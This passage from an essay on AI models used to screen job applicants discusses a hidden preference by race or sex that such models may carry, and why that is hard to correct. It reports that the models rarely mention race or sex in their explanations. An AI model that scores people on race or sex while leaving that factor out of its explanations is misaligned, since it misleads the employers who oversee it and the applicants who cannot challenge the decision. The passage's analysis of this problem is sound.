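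These problems are harder to fix when the preference is hidden. Employers cannot adjust for a preference they do not know about, and an employer whose policy already favours female applicants could favour them twice. Applicants cannot challenge the preference either, especially since models rarely mention race or sex in their explanations. Someone who openly adopts a preference can be asked to justify its size and to end it when it is no longer needed, but nobody has taken that responsibility for an accidental one.

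Removing the preference might make final outcomes less equal at some firms, whatever the objections to how it arose. That possibility is a reason to measure discrimination at each stage of hiring and address it there, for example by recruiting more widely or giving every candidate the same structured interview. These measures can help the groups that face discrimination at a particular employer without making any applicant's score depend on race or sex.
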